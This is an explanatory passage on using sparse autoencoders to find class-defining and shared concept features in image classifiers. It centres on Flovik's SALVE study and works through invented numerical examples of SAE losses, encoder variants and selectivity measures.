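# Finding a neural network's own concepts with sparse autoencoders: features that define one class and features that several classes share

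## What is a concept basis, and what makes it the network's own?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. It computes many layers of numbers between the pixels and the scores, and the people who train it do not choose what those numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training, and one approach is to look for a concept basis, which is a set of directions in the space of a layer's numbers. Each direction corresponds to one recognisable thing in the picture, such as a tower or the dimpled surface of a golf ball, and adding a few directions together rebuilds what the layer computed. The word "basis" is used loosely, because the set may hold more directions than the space has dimensions.

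A common tool for finding such a set is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the layer's numbers from a code in which only a few entries are large. Each entry of the code, together with the direction it adds to the reconstruction, is a feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention versions from 2011 and 2014 that were trained directly on images and learned features such as edges. SAEs became prominent in 2023 and 2024, when researchers trained them on the activations of language models and found features for things like Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Vision researchers later began using them too.

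### A small classifier and its last layer

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) studies how to find and edit a network's features, mainly in a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Flovik replaced its last layer with one that has ten outputs, then trained the network for ten more passes on Imagenette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes that includes church, petrol pump, golf ball and chain saw.

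For every photograph, the layers before the last one produce 512 maps, each of which records how strongly one learned filter responded at each place in the picture. The network then averages each map into a single number, which gives a list of 512 numbers, x = (x₁, …, x₅₁₂). The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. This one comes from the penultimate layer, the last before the labels.

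The final layer is a linear map. For each class it holds 512 weights and one constant, and it computes the score of the class, its logit, by weighing and adding:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂ + b

With ten classes, the network produces ten logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest one. Any information about a photograph that affects the prediction must pass through the 512 numbers in the penultimate layer, and each logit is just a weighted sum of those numbers. This makes the penultimate layer a convenient place to look for concepts.

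### Why single neurons make poor units

Some of the 512 entries, or neurons, may each stand for one thing, but a neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an older image network, InceptionV1, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and another that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. The same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate that neuron as strongly as possible show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it doesn't seem to be responding to a subtle property that they all share.

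Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar case in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, a larger relative of Flovik's network. Channel 1660 matters for two classes, digital clock and cauliflower. To test whether it responds to one concept or two, they measured which channels one layer earlier drive it for clocks and which drive it for cauliflowers. The two profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same profile. This is thin evidence on its own, because it is only just under their chosen cut-off of 0.5. They provided more convincing evidence by splitting every channel in the layer that fell under the cut-off into two new ones. On average, the first new channel gave 114% of the original response to the first class and −9% of the response to the second, while the other gave −21% and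 125%.

One likely reason that single neurons mix concepts is that the network has too few neurons to give each concept its own. Olah and colleagues found a layer of InceptionV1 with a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron. They called this superposition.

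In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in a network small enough to draw. They gave it five features to store in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were dense, the trained network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

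Superposition causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and cautions that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their result from toy models carries over to real networks. In Flovik's network, 512 dimensions leave ample room for ten classes, so any crowding presumably comes from the many finer concepts that the network learned from ImageNet.

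Neurons are still better units than random directions. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many distinct labelled concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image network. When they rotated the layer's axes at random, the number fell by 80%. But a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same outputs as before, so the classifier's predictions alone can never show which axes are the right ones.

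### Concepts as directions that add up

If concepts do not correspond to single neurons, they may still correspond to directions, which are fixed combinations of neurons. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way. One reason to expect this is that layers mostly compute weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in a single step. This reason is especially strong for the penultimate layer, because only a weighted sum follows it.

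In an invented example with three neurons, "church building" has the direction (2, 1, 0), "tower" has (0, 1, 1) and "petrol pump" has (1, 0, 2). A photograph of a church with a tower might contain two units of church building, one of tower and none of petrol pump, which gives 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 1).

| Photograph | The three neurons | Church, tower, pump |
|---|---|---|
| Church with a tower | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
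| Church without a tower | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Tall, column-shaped petrol pump | (2, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Low petrol pump | (2, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 2) |

Every neuron here is ambiguous. The first responds to churches and pumps, the second to churches and towers, and the third to towers and pumps. The right-hand column holds the same information in better units, so one can identify the tower directly from it.

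The logits come apart in the same way. Let the church class have the weights (1, 2, −1) and no constant. The church with a tower then scores 4 + 6 − 1 = 9. In the new units, each unit of church adds 4 to that score, each unit of tower adds 1 and each unit of pump takes away 1, and 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 is again 9. In general, if x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions and the a's are amounts, then

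z = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + b

and each feature makes its own separate contribution to each class. With a real SAE the sum rebuilds x only approximately, so a remainder is left over.

Any three directions that do not lie in one plane would also rebuild the four vectors exactly. The argument for using church, tower and pump is that they describe the four photographs with six non-zero numbers, whereas the neurons need ten. An SAE's training loss includes a similar preference for fewer non-zero numbers. But reducing that count can also mislead. If we allow a fourth direction and give each photograph its own, the count drops to four, but the tower is no longer a separate concept.

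The example has no more directions than neurons, so the gain comes entirely from choosing better directions. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features come closer to having a single meaning than the original neurons do, even when the SAE has only as many features as the layer has neurons.

For SAEs, researchers usually state the hypothesis in a stronger form. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active at once. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that a set of directions can meet all three and still mean nothing to a person. *Into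 the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, proposes instead that concepts are convex regions, in which an activation is a blend of a few landmark examples ("a rabbit among animals, brown among colors"). A single direction would then at best approximate a concept.

### Concepts that people supply, and concepts that come out of the network

If directions are good enough for representing concepts, we can either choose a concept and look for its direction, or look for directions first and then see which concepts they represent.

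*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) takes the former route with a method called TCAV. To find out whether stripes raise a network's zebra score, a user collects a few dozen photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activation vectors. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for stripes. The user then calculates, for each zebra photograph, whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would. Kim and colleagues point out that a random set of photographs also yields a vector, so they repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

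Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, compares a network's units with concepts from their Broden collection of images, in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method finds the image regions where the unit's response is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the marked regions for every concept. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 4% of the combined area, which is a lenient threshold. A unit that responds cleanly to something outside Broden scores badly, even if its meaning might be clear to a person.

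Both methods can only test concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. With TCAV, a person would have to suspect that towers matter to the petrol pump class before gathering photographs of towers. Peng and colleagues distinguish methods that take concepts as input from methods that produce them as output. SAEs have a mediocre record when the concept is already known. In an evaluation they describe, covering 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE codes did no better than classifiers built on the language model's raw activations. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody can name the relevant concept in advance. Their evidence comes from language models, but the reasoning applies equally to images.

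Flovik calls features of this second sort "model-native", meaning that they come from the network's own activations rather than from a list that people supplied. The SAE in that study does not receive the class labels, but the classifier learned from them, so the classes have already shaped the activations. Model-native features may include things that no one would have put on a list.

"Model-native" fairly describes where an SAE's data came from, but it takes experiments to settle whether the network itself uses the SAE's concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different sets of directions reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in an SAE's size, sparsity or starting point can produce a different set. On their account, supervised methods and SAEs both produce a set of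 directions in activation space but select it differently. An SAE's own assumptions affect that selection. Mencattini and colleagues show this for SAEs that process an image patch by patch. The training loss treats neighbouring patches as unrelated, and one object's concept can end up scattered over several features. Flovik's SAE receives one averaged vector per photograph, so it cannot have this problem, but its loss still favours some descriptions over others. People also still have to name the features.

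### Class-defining features and shared features

In Flovik's ten-class network, the SAE produced two kinds of features. A class-defining feature responds strongly and consistently to one class and little to the others. The church feature, for example, is the dominant feature for photographs of churches. A shared feature responds to something found in several classes. Flovik's example responds to churches and to tower-shaped petrol pumps, and the photographs that activate it most fit its name, "Tower Feature". Flovik then edited the network along this feature to see which classes depended on it.

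Whether a feature defines one class or is shared by several depends on the list of classes. If Imagenette also included lighthouses and castles, four classes would share the tower feature. Without petrol pumps, it might count as one of the features that define the church class.

A shared feature also differs from a neuron with several meanings, although both respond to more than one class. Hesse and colleagues had to separate the two cases before they could call channel 1660 mixed, because a channel that matters for several breeds of dog may simply respond to something the breeds have in common. Church towers and tower-shaped pumps look alike, so a single shared feature could respond to both, whereas a neuron that responds to clocks and cauliflowers probably has more than one meaning. Average responses per class would look much the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining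 the images or the earlier layers.

For a shared feature to appear at all, the network must also use roughly the same direction for the concept in each class. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this consistency in 46 vision models. For a change such as two to three, or clean to dirty, they estimated the direction in one setting (handwritten digits, say) and checked whether it also described the change in another (raised fingers). The direction beat chance in 99.1% of tests within one setting, but in only 52.2% of tests across settings. In one model trained on class labels, as Flovik's was, the change from two to three failed to carry over in 8 of 12 pairs of settings. Changes of object, such as dog to horse across photographs and sketches, carried over 99.3% of the time, probably because the shapes stay the same.

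A tower looks more like the dog and the horse than like the number three, which is encouraging for Flovik's example. For more abstract concepts, a network trained on labels may well hold a separate direction for each class. An SAE would then return several features for what a person would call one concept, and each would seem to define a single class.

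## How does an autoencoder turn activations into features?

To train an SAE, the researcher first chooses a layer of the classifier. They then run a set of photographs through the classifier and store the layer's activation vector for each one. The SAE is trained only on these stored vectors, and the classifier does not change.

The choice of layer also determines how many vectors each photograph supplies. Flovik took one averaged vector per photograph. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP's image network divides each picture into a grid of 14 × 14 patches and computes 197 vectors, one for each patch and one for the whole picture. Patch vectors allow an SAE to learn features of small regions.

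### Encoding and decoding

In the standard design, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a code f, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + p)

x̂ = Df + q

The matrix E has one row for each feature. The encoder uses each row to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in x, as the classifier's last layer does for each class, and then adds a constant from p. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The matrix D has one column for each feature, and this decoder column is the feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of the code, then adds the results and a constant vector q.

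In the earlier example with three invented neurons, the directions are (2, 1, 0) for church building, (0, 1, 1) for tower and (1, 0, 2) for petrol pump. An encoder that recovers the right amounts has the row (0.4, 0.2, −0.2) for church, (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) for tower and (0.2, −0.4, 0.4) for pump, with all constants at zero. The church with a tower had the activation vector (4, 3, 1). Its church entry is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2, its tower entry is 1 and its pump entry is 0. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds the results, which gives the original vector (4, 3, 1).

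The row that detects a feature can differ a lot from the column that the feature adds. The church column has a zero for the third neuron, but the church row has a negative weight there, because activity in that neuron is evidence of towers or pumps instead.

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short code. A sparse autoencoder's code can be longer than its input, since only a few entries are supposed to be large at once. In *Towards monosemanticity*, for example, the AI company Anthropic decomposed a language-model layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

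*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes classical sparse coding as the formal ancestor of SAEs. Classical sparse coding has no encoder and searches for the best code separately for each activation vector. An SAE's encoder replaces that search with a single pass through one layer. This makes the SAE fast enough for very large collections of activations, but its code only approximates the one a full search would find.

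### What the loss rewards

The SAE starts with random weights, and training adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the numbers in x. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses.

To see how the two terms trade off, suppose an SAE has one church feature and one tower feature, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. A photograph contains 3 units of church and 0.4 units of tower. Because the columns are perpendicular, we can work out each entry separately. If the true amount is a, the entry f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative.

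| λ | Best code (church, tower) | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (2.9, 0.3) | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 1 | (2.5, 0) | 0.41 | 2.5 | 2.91 |
| 6 | (0, 0) | 9.16 | 0 | 9.16 |

At λ = 1 the small tower entry becomes zero, because keeping it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. A penalty on the squares of the entries would only shrink it from 0.4 to 0.2 at the same λ, and no finite λ would bring it to zero.

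As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes every active entry too small by the same amount, which researchers call shrinkage. The church entry falls from 3 to 2.5 even though the church is clearly present, and this drop accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41 squared error.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, reports the same trade-off in SAEs with 131,072 features trained on a layer of a small language model. Raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 cut the average number of active features per input from about 82 to 33 to 9, but increased the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. These numbers don't show which setting is best. According to the notes, the loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the features are, so researchers have to look at the features as well.

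The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If all the activations were ten times larger, the squared error would grow a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold. Anthropic therefore rescales the activation vectors in each data set to a standard average length before training, so that the same λ has a similar effect on different models.

During training, some features may die, meaning they output zero for every input. A dead ReLU feature gets no gradient from this loss, so it stays dead. Anthropic's recipe raises λ from zero over the first 5% of training and ends with fewer than 1% of features dead.

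### Other ways to make a code sparse

The best-known variants of the standard design change the encoder's rule for which entries to keep and leave the decoder unchanged. The table shows four of these rules applied to the same invented numbers, which represent the encoder's values for two photographs before any are cut.

| Rule | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | (2.6, 0.9, 0.6, −1.2) | (1.8, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) |
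| ReLU | (2.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0) | (1.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.8 | (2.6, 0.9, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, K = 2 | (2.6, 0.9, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0.3, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, K = 2 | (2.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0) | (1.8, 0, 0, 0) |

TopK keeps the K largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, but every photograph gets the same number of features, whether it shows a golf ball on a lawn or a crowded street. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some photographs can keep more features than others. With two photographs and K = 2, it keeps the four largest entries overall, and here three belong to photograph A and one to photograph B.

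JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Entries below the threshold become zero, and entries above it keep their full value. The number of active features can therefore vary, but the SAE still needs a penalty to keep it low. The original version adds a fixed penalty for each non-zero entry. In the church example, a penalty of 1 per entry would remove the tower and leave the church at 3, with an error of 0.16 instead of 0.41. Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually doesn't change the code, so training relies on an approximate gradient.

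Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a JumpReLU recipe with a different penalty, which levels off as an entry grows. With the suggested settings, the penalty is almost exactly the same for an entry of 10 as for an entry of 1, so it does little to shrink features that are clearly active. The recipe also adds a small penalty on features that fail to fire, which reduces the number of dead ones.

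Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) showed in *AbsTopK* that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are each the first step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse codes, and that only the penalty or limit differs among the three. The church example was a simple case, where the best code came from subtracting λ/2 from each amount and setting any negative result to zero. A ReLU encoder with a constant of −λ/2 computes exactly this. One step is enough when the columns are perpendicular. Otherwise, more steps would improve the code, but an SAE takes only the first.

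Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss instead of the cut. They arrange the features in nested groups, such as the first 100, the first 1,000 and all 10,000. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the errors of all the groups. The first 100 features therefore have to cover as much as possible, which favours broad concepts, and later features can add the details. The design is meant to counter feature absorption, where a general feature stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific feature already covers them. A "dog" feature might stop responding to poodles once a "poodle" feature exists.

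TopK generally gives a better trade-off between sparsity and error than the L1 design. Anthropic confirmed this in a replication, and found a similar gain for Gated SAEs, which use separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly. But the size of the gain varies. Wang and colleagues compared several designs on a layer of the language model GPT-2. With 3,072 features, the normalised error was 0.064 for ReLU and 0.014 for TopK. TopK's error rose to 0.059 with 6,144 features and fell to 0.010 with 12,288, while ReLU's was 0.064 at all three sizes. Adding features should not quadruple the error, so some of these differences probably come from tuning.

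Two SAE designs with similar reconstruction errors can also find different concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts lie in activation space. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK makes features compete, which allows more flexible boundaries, but it assumes that every concept needs the same number of features. In their experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit these assumptions.

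### SALVE's linear autoencoder

Flovik used something simpler than any of these. The SALVE autoencoder has no ReLU and no other cut:

z = Ex + p

x̂ = Dz + q

Each entry of the code is a plain weighted sum that can be positive or negative. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, as in the standard design. Flovik trained one such SAE on ResNet-18 and another on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. ViT-B/16 splits a photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and adds one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and feeds the final layer. The SAE for ViT-B/16 takes as input the class token after the last transformer block.

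| Setting | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the SAE | 512 averaged map values | 768 numbers of the class token |
| Penalty weight λ | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 32 | 16 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, falls by a fifth every 200 epochs. In the last 200 epochs, it is about 41% of its initial value.

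The paper does not state how many features the SAEs have, only that the latent dimensionality is low. It mentions a "Latent 19" in a further experiment on CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes, for which Flovik kept the same SAE design and settings. The SAEs must therefore have at least 19 features, but they could have far more. This is a serious gap because the number affects how finely an SAE can divide up concepts, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess it.

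Without its L1 penalty, this autoencoder would be closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Peng and colleagues note that when the encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA achieves the lowest possible reconstruction error. An autoencoder that matches this error has found the same subspace, but not necessarily the same axes, because it could mix the entries of its code in any reversible way and the decoder could undo the mixing. So in SALVE the reconstruction error can be the same whether a feature represents church or a blend of church and golf ball, and only the penalty can favour one over the other.

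### How a code can escape its penalty

However, the L1 penalty can fall without the code becoming any sparser. Suppose we halve all the encoder's weights and constants and double the decoder's columns. In the church example, the code (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0), and the columns for church and tower become (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2). The reconstruction is still 1 × (4, 2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2, 2) = (4, 3, 1), but the sum of the code has dropped from 3 to 1.5, so the L1 penalty has halved. After ten such halvings, the sum is about 0.003, but the code still has two nonzero entries.

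Dividing a feature's encoder row and constant by any positive number s divides its activation by s, because dividing ReLU's input by s divides its output by s. Multiplying the feature's decoder column by s then keeps the reconstruction unchanged, while the feature's L1 penalty is s times smaller. If nothing limits the size of the columns, the penalty can always be reduced this way, so the loss has no minimum that balances error against sparsity.

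The usual remedy is to fix the length of every decoder column at 1. A feature's entry then equals the length of the vector that it adds to the reconstruction, and the only way to lower its cost is to add less. Anthropic did this in its first SAEs. Anthropic later let the columns vary and multiplied each entry in the penalty by the length of its column:

penalty = λ(|f₁|‖d₁‖ + |f₂|‖d₂‖ + …)

Halving an entry and doubling its decoder column now leaves the loss unchanged. The team considered this the most important change from their earlier setup. After training, they multiply each encoder row by the length of its decoder column and divide the column by that length, which returns the columns to unit length without changing any reconstruction.

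*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the L1 penalty with a measure that ignores the code's overall size. The measure divides the sum of the absolute values by the code's Euclidean length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. With four entries, (3, 0, 0, 0) scores 0 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1, and halving either code leaves its score unchanged. The autoencoder therefore can't lower the penalty by shrinking the whole code, though shrinking one entry relative to the others still changes the score.

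Neither SALVE's published model definition nor its loss limits the size of the decoder columns, so training could lower the L1 penalty by shrinking the code and enlarging the columns to compensate. How far it did so would depend on the step sizes and the number of steps. Flovik still finds a fairly sparse pattern, with one feature dominating each class on average. The reconstruction term doesn't favor such a pattern, so the L1 penalty probably shaped the code even if its effect weakened during training.

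Unconstrained column lengths also make the entries hard to compare between features. If two features add equally long vectors to the reconstruction, but one has a column of length 1 and the other a column of length 10, the first will have entries ten times as large. Flovik ranks features by their average entries, so a feature could rank low merely because its column is long. Rescaling the columns to unit length after training, and the entries to match, would remove this problem without changing the reconstruction.

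### What a linear encoder cannot do

A linear encoder also produces few exact zeros. In the church example, the pump's entry was 0 only because the invented numbers fitted perfectly. If the first neuron's activation is 4.1 instead of 4, the code becomes (2.04, 0.96, 0.02). A ReLU encoder with a constant of −0.05 would turn the last entry back into zero, though it would also slightly lower the other two. A linear encoder has no such cutoff, so its entry for a feature is zero only when the activation vector lies exactly on one flat surface, which real activations seldom do.

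SALVE's codes are therefore sparse only in that most entries are small. Counting the active features in a photograph would require choosing a cut-off above which an entry counts as active.

The second limitation applies to SAEs with more features than dimensions. Suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and only one concept is present at a time. A ReLU encoder can use the three directions as its rows. The concept that is present then gets 1, and the other two get −½, which ReLU turns into zero. The code is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), as it should be.

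No linear encoder can produce these three codes at every strength of the concepts. The three directions add up to zero, so without added constants their codes must also add up to zero, but the desired codes add up to (1, 1, 1). Adding constants can give the right codes at one strength, but not also at twice that strength. If its rows are shortened to two-thirds of their length, a linear encoder reconstructs all three vectors perfectly, but the first vector's code is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which uses all three features although only one concept is present.

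Similarly, if a linear encoder computes 4,000 entries from 512 numbers, at most 512 entries can vary independently and the rest are fixed mixtures of those, so extra features add little. How much this matters for SALVE depends on its number of features, which is not stated. With a few dozen it would hardly matter, and ten classes may not need more. Flovik acknowledges that a simple linear SAE reaches its limits on more varied data and suggests TopK, Gated or JumpReLU designs for such data. On CIFAR-100, the features overlapped more between classes, but Flovik did not retune the SAE for that experiment, so an unsuitable penalty weight may have caused some of the overlap.

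### Too little penalty and too much

Flovik found that the penalty weight strongly affected the features. When it was too low, the code was less sparse and several features responded to the same class. Suppressing any one of them barely changed the classifier's prediction because the others still supported it. When the weight was too high, some classes no longer had a feature. The best value differed between ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, and the settings in the table above reflect this.

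These observations are general and don't include measurements of how the features changed as λ rose. They are consistent with the small example, where a λ of 0.2 kept even the faint tower and a λ of 6 removed the church. They also mean that the clean correspondence between features and classes in SALVE depends partly on Flovik's choice of λ.

### Positive and negative entries

Without ReLU, a feature can have a negative entry, and the decoder then subtracts its column. Flipping the signs of a feature's encoder row, constant and decoder column changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so it is arbitrary which side is positive. Flovik treats both sides as meaningful and ranks the features for each class by the absolute value of their average entry. A feature that is consistently negative for churches can therefore rank first for that class, while one that is strongly positive for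 half the churches and strongly negative for the other half averages to about zero and ranks low.

Classical sparse coding used signed codes too. Zhu and colleagues argue that SAEs should return to them, because a ReLU encoder has to split a concept with two opposite ends into two features. Their AbsTopK design keeps the K entries with the largest absolute values. For photograph A above, with K = 2, it would keep 2.6 and −1.2. In a language model, AbsTopK produced a feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, it did better than TopK and JumpReLU at reconstructing activations and on a set of tests of finding and steering concepts.

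But a feature that fires both positively and negatively need not have two opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues trained signed SAEs on two language models. Between 4% and 77% of the features fired often enough on both sides to be measured reliably, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. When the researchers compared the two sides without knowing which SAE a feature came from, they rarely found an opposition they could name. Two unrelated concepts can share one feature if they seldom occur together, much as cat faces and car fronts shared a neuron in InceptionV1. The finding concerns language models, but nothing in SALVE's loss prevents the same thing from happening with photographs. A feature that is strongly positive for churches might be negative for an unrelated class, so the photographs at its negative end need to be examined separately.

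## How can one tell a class-defining feature from a shared one?

Whether a feature is class-defining or shared depends on how it behaves across whole classes, but an SAE's code describes only one photograph at a time. A researcher therefore runs labelled photographs through the classifier and the SAE, records each feature's activations, and summarises them by class. Different ways of summarising them can give different answers for the same feature.

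This invented example has four classes of 100 photographs each and five features. A feature's activation is 10 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, except that the two-sided feature's activation is −10 on half of the golf ball photographs. The table shows how many photographs each feature fires on.

| Feature | Church | Petrol pump | Golf ball | Chain saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 90 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
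| Tower | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-sided | 0 | 0 | 100 (half negative) | 0 |
| Rare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The church feature is class-defining, and churches and petrol pumps share the tower feature. The other three features are there to test the measures.

### Three measures

Flovik averages each feature's activations over all the photographs of a class. This class-conditional mean is

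μ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

where f₁ to fₙ are the feature's activations for the n photographs. The feature with the largest absolute value of μ counts as dominant for that class. In the example, the church feature has means of 9.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the four classes, and the tower feature has 4, 4, 1 and 1.

Label entropy starts from the feature instead and measures how widely its activation spreads over the labels. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, used it to sort the 49,152 features of an SAE trained on CLIP. They add up a feature's activations for each label and divide by the total, which gives each label a share p. The entropy is then

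H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if all the activation comes from one label. With four labels, it is highest when all four shares are equal, at ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The church feature's shares are 0.90, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, so its entropy is 0.095 + 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.129, or about 0.43 nats. The tower feature's shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so its entropy is about 1.19 nats.

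Pointwise mutual information (PMI) ignores how strongly a feature fires and only counts how often. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, define it for one feature and one class as

PMI = ln( P(fires | class) / P(fires) )

The church feature fires on 90% of churches but only 25% of all photographs, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the church class is ln 3.6, or 1.28. Its PMI with the golf ball class is −2.12. The tower feature has a PMI of 0.47 with both churches and petrol pumps, and −0.92 with each of the other two classes. Stępień and colleagues count how often a feature fires because the size of an activation depends partly on the length of the decoder column, and one large activation could otherwise dominate the score.

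Entropy and PMI are closely related here because the classes are the same size and every firing is equally strong. If we weight a feature's four PMI values by its shares and add them up, we get exactly ln 4 − H, which is 0.95 for the church feature. Entropy therefore summarises the four PMI values in one number. The tower feature's entropy of 1.19 shows that it is spread across classes, but we need the PMI values to see which classes it favours.

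| Feature | Largest class mean | Label entropy | Highest PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 9.0 (church) | 0.43 | 1.28 (church) |
| Tower | 4 (church, pump) | 1.19 | 0.47 (church, pump) |
| Constant | 10 (all four) | 1.39 | 0 (all four) |
| Two-sided | 0 (all four) | 0 | 1.39 (golf ball) |
| Rare | 0.3 (chain saw) | 0 | 1.39 (chain saw) |

For the two-sided feature, the last two columns use absolute values.

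### Where the measures fail

Ranking features by class mean puts the constant feature first for all four classes, ahead of the church feature even for churches. Subtracting each feature's average over all photographs before ranking would prevent this. Features like the constant one do occur. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) describes an SAE in which a few features fired on all 5,000 images of cats, and divides the frequently active features into class-specific and universal ones.

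Another remedy is to compare the class with everything else. If m is the feature's mean over all photographs outside the class, the index (μ − m)/(μ + m) is 0.93 for the church feature with churches and 0 for the constant feature. But Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that this index greatly overstates how selective single neurons in AlexNet are. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they examined scored above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their 60 strongest images from a single class. One neuron scored 0.81 for both maypole and chain saw, although the most common class among its strongest images was orangutan. A score of 0.81 means only that the class mean is nearly ten times the average elsewhere, and with 1,000 classes, several can reach that score for the same neuron.

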